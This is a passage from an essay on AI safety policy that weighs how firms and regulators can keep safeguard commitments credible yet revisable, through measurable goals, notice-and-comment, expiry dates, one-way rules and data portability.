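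OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports a similar statement that the safeguards were part of a broader tightening as models improved. The breach and the Astra finding came so close together that outsiders can't separate their effects. But the immediate shutdown in July came before the Astra finding, so the breach must have caused at least the shutdown.

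### Why credibility conflicts with learning

OpenAI could tighten its rules in weeks because it needed nobody's consent, and it could loosen them just as easily. This is the central difficulty with planned revision. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. A promise is useful to other people only if they can rely on it.
2. They can rely on it only if breaking it would cost the company more than keeping it.
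3. Nobody yet knows which AI rules will work, so some of today's promises are mistaken.
4. A company will correct a mistaken promise only if changing it costs less than keeping it.
5. Therefore, the more a company must pay to break a promise, the less likely it is to correct a mistaken one.

Suppose a company has promised to run a test that costs $30 million a year and turns out to be useless, and to maintain a valuable safeguard that costs $100 million a year. If dropping either promise would cost it $50 million a year in lost trust, it will keep the useless test and drop the safeguard. At $120 million it will keep both, and at $20 million it will drop both. No penalty that is the same for both promises would make it drop only the test, because the safeguard costs more.

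Central banking has a version of this problem. In 1992 Susanne Lohmann argued that a government should appoint an independent central banker but keep the power to overrule the banker, with a fixed penalty large enough that it would do so only in a crisis. This works in her model because the government gains most from overruling when the economy most needs it, but an AI company may gain most from breaking a promise when the promise is doing the most good.

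The fifth step fails, however, if some kinds of change can be made harder than others. In the example, a penalty that applied only to removing effective safeguards would solve the problem. But somebody would have to judge which safeguards are effective, and the company is badly placed to do so. Most proposals for reconciling credibility with learning are attempts to make harmful changes difficult while keeping useful ones easy, without relying on the company's own judgement.

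### Fixing the goal and leaving the method open

A rule can fix what companies must achieve and let them change how they achieve it. The EU's rule on marking AI-generated content partly works this way. It requires marks to be "robust", among other things, but names no technique, so a better format could replace the current one without a new law.

One objection to a loose goal is that it is hard to enforce. "Robust" could mean that a mark survives cropping or that it survives a determined forger. A measurable goal would be easier to enforce. For example, regulators could require that 95% of a generator's pictures still carry a readable mark after someone posts them on the largest social networks. The company could use any format that met this requirement. An inspector who posted 400 pictures and could read the marks on 380 would be fairly confident that the true share was between 93% and 97%.

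This would also show that social networks need a goal too, which the current wording obscures. If a network deletes the marks, the generator's maker would fail the test through no fault of its own. An open method also does little for a newsroom that has to read whatever format each company chooses. The European code plans a common system, due by February 2027, that would send each query to the right detector. If newsrooms' software relied on that system rather than on particular formats, a company could change its format without every newsroom having to change as well.

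### Notice and reasons

SB 53 lets companies revise their frameworks as long as they explain material changes. This keeps honest corrections easy to make and makes embarrassing ones somewhat harder. The explanations also create a public record of why a company abandoned a practice.

But companies can always find reasons for a change, and giving them did not stop Google or Anthropic from dropping promises. SB 53 also allows a company to publish its justification up to 30 days after the change, when critics can no longer influence it. American agencies generally have to publish a draft rule, invite comments and respond to the main ones before the rule takes effect. A company could do the same for any change that would reduce a safeguard, with an exception for emergencies. The comment period should not apply to changes that add protection. It would have been dangerous, for example, for OpenAI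 to wait for comments before isolating its test environments in July.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces someone to decide whether to keep a rule. The White House commitments have no expiry date, so nobody has had to decide whether to keep them.

One objection is that renewal becomes a formality. In 2021 the EU passed a temporary exemption from its privacy rules so that messaging companies could keep voluntarily scanning for images of child sexual abuse. It was due to expire in August 2024, but lawmakers had not agreed on a permanent law, so they extended it to April 2026. The opposite risk is that a useful protection lapses because legislators are busy or deadlocked.

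Expiry dates may work better for hazard lists than for laws. A clinic that installed Llama Guard has little reason to notice that MLCommons has since revised its hazard list. If each copy of the list carried an expiry date two years after its release, the software would warn the developer from that date that a newer list might exist and show what had changed. The developer could adopt the new list, keep the old one or write another.

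The filter should keep working after the warning appears, because even an outdated filter would protect the clinic's patients better than one that had stopped working. Many developers will ignore the warning, so the expiry date would help most with developers who care about their categories but don't know that the categories are out of date. The date would be easy to add because the list is only text in a template.

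### Making weakening harder than strengthening

A company could let its staff add safeguards immediately but require board approval, advance notice or an outside review before removing any. Anthropic's promise not to lower its existing protections against biological weapons is one-way in this sense. OpenAI also describes policy as moving in one direction when it urges governments to learn from experience and keep "strengthening rules as capabilities evolve".

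This addresses the conflict between credibility and learning more directly than an expiry date, because it hinders only changes that are likely to be harmful. But people often disagree about which direction is weaker. If Meta removed prostitution from Llama Guard's list of sex-related crimes, the filter would flag less. A health charity for sex workers would call this a correction, while an anti-trafficking group might call it a weakening. A stricter filter can also do harm, for example by blocking medical advice that somebody needs.

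A one-way rule also preserves mistakes of excess caution. If the rule treated every test as a safeguard, the useless $30 million test in the earlier example would be hard to drop. Companies that expect this may promise less. The rule would work best for safeguards whose strength can be measured and for which stronger is nearly always better, such as the security of model weights. Changes to hazard categories would be better left to an independent panel that heard from the people affected than to a one-way rule.

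### Portability

The remaining proposal follows Collingridge's own advice to make correction easier. Regulators could require AI companies to let customers export their data, tools and settings in a form that a competitor can read. Customers could then leave a vendor whose safeguards had worsened, which would also make the vendor's promises more credible. In Burnat and Davidson's model, though, portability alone reduced expected harm by only about a quarter, much less than an independent audit did.

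Portability also needs a shared format for whatever people are moving, and that format can become locked in too. For image marks, the equivalent requirement is that software can read both an old format and its replacement during a changeover, so that newsrooms don't all have to switch on the same day. But if the old format has a known weakness and software still accepts it, forgers will keep using it, however secure the new one is. Web encryption had the same problem. Attackers tricked browsers into using outdated versions, and the eventual remedy was to stop supporting those versions. A changeover between image mark formats would therefore need an end date, like the one C2PA set for its interim trust list.
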